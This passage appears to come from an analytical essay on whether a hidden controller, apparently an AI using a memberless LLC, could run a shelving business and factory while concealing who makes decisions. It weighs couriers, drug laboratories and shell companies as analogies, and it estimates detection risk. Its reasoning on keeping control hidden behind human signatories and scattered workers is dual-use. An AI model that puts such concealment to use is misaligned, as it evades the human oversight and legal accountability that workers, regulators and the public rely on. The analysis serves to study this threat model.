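A supporter of the comparison could reply that Shelfworks only needs to hide who makes the decisions, not the factory itself. Its legal wrapper would let it sign a lease and order steel, as LoPucki warned, and it could hire a plant manager to recruit everyone else. Its suppliers would get a real company name for their invoices and would mostly care whether it paid on time.

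The three cases partly support this argument. If people will risk prison for a payer they have never met, a lawful job with punctual wages should be much easier to fill. It wouldn't need to pay double the average wage to compensate for the risk of arrest. The North Koreans' skilled jobs also suggest that people can work together for a long time without knowing who a colleague really is.

The opposing argument is that the couriers and saboteurs were easy to hide because their work was so easy to divide. A shop can replace a courier within a day. A factory that lost 26% of its workers every month would always be training new ones, and some of its machines would be dangerous for beginners to use. Someone also has to notice when a saw guard is broken and stop the line, and a safety inspector will want to talk to whoever is responsible.

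A factory is also much easier to lose all at once, because everyone works in one building. At the 0.01% monthly rate assumed earlier, 1,000 workers would cause an average of 1.2 reports a year. If the workers are scattered and each report exposes only one of them, a concealed employer loses about one worker a year, which would barely affect it. If any report exposes the whole site, the employer has a 70% chance each year of losing everything.

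Drug laboratories are the closest these organizations come to running factories. They need premises, equipment and regular deliveries of chemicals. In 2023 a Russian court jailed the organizers of one that had made three tons of a synthetic stimulant, according to Daly and Shortis. Police had discovered the network while looking for stolen cars. So a concealed organization can run a production site for some time, but a chance discovery can end it.

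Recent cases from Russia are consistent with this. Российская газета's *В России пресекли деятельность крупного наркосиндиката* (2026) reports 27 arrests in a network of laboratories that supplied online shops, and the seizure of more than 150 kg of drugs and 300 kg of raw chemicals. Another group made drugs in private houses, and police have detained 29 people and connected the group to at least 57 crimes in 2024 and 2025, according to Lenta.ru's *Международный наркосиндикат варил наркотики в домах россиян* (2026). A third laboratory was in a rented hangar on an industrial estate, according to Lenta.ru's *Нелегал из Европы стал наркодилером в России* (2026). Deliveries can also expose an organization. Lenta.ru's *В российском регионе онлайн-наркомаркет рухнул после одной посылки* (2026) reports the arrest of an online shop's founders and staff in Crimea and attributes the shop's collapse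 to a single parcel.

Police found all of these laboratories and shops, so we can't use them to estimate how many remain hidden. Daly and Shortis think the number of laboratories is growing. But even a successful laboratory is a poor model for a shelf factory, because its product is valuable for its weight. A shop owner told them that a kilogram of mephedrone, a common synthetic drug, sells wholesale for about $7,500. A small group can make that in a house, abandon the house if a neighbour becomes suspicious, and still make a profit. A kilogram of shelving sells for a few dollars, so Shelfworks would need big machines, a large building and years of steady production to earn back what it spent.

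Building the factory would involve still more outsiders. The builder would want staged payments and someone who could approve changes to the plans. The local authority would want a permit application, and the electricity company would want a contract. An insurer might refuse to cover the site without knowing who runs it. Unlike banks, most of these organizations don't have to identify a beneficial owner, and several might accept a company name. But they would all want someone to call about problems, and many would expect payment in ordinary money.

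The evidence from couriers and saboteurs therefore applies fairly well to scattered, simple work and badly to a factory. Fitting shelves is somewhere in between. Like a courier, Luis works alone on separate jobs, but he goes into customers' homes, and they will want to complain to someone if a shelf falls down. An employer could probably hide who controls it for longer with 1,000 fitters than with 1,000 factory workers, though each fitter would also have customers who might complain.

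Ordinary shell companies are a better comparison for the factory than drug shops are, because they too have real names, leases and invoices while concealing who is in charge. They usually do this by having a human sign documents for them. Shelfworks's plant manager could sign for the factory, but a manager who really ran the site would be a human controller, like the treasurer a memberless LLC might hire.
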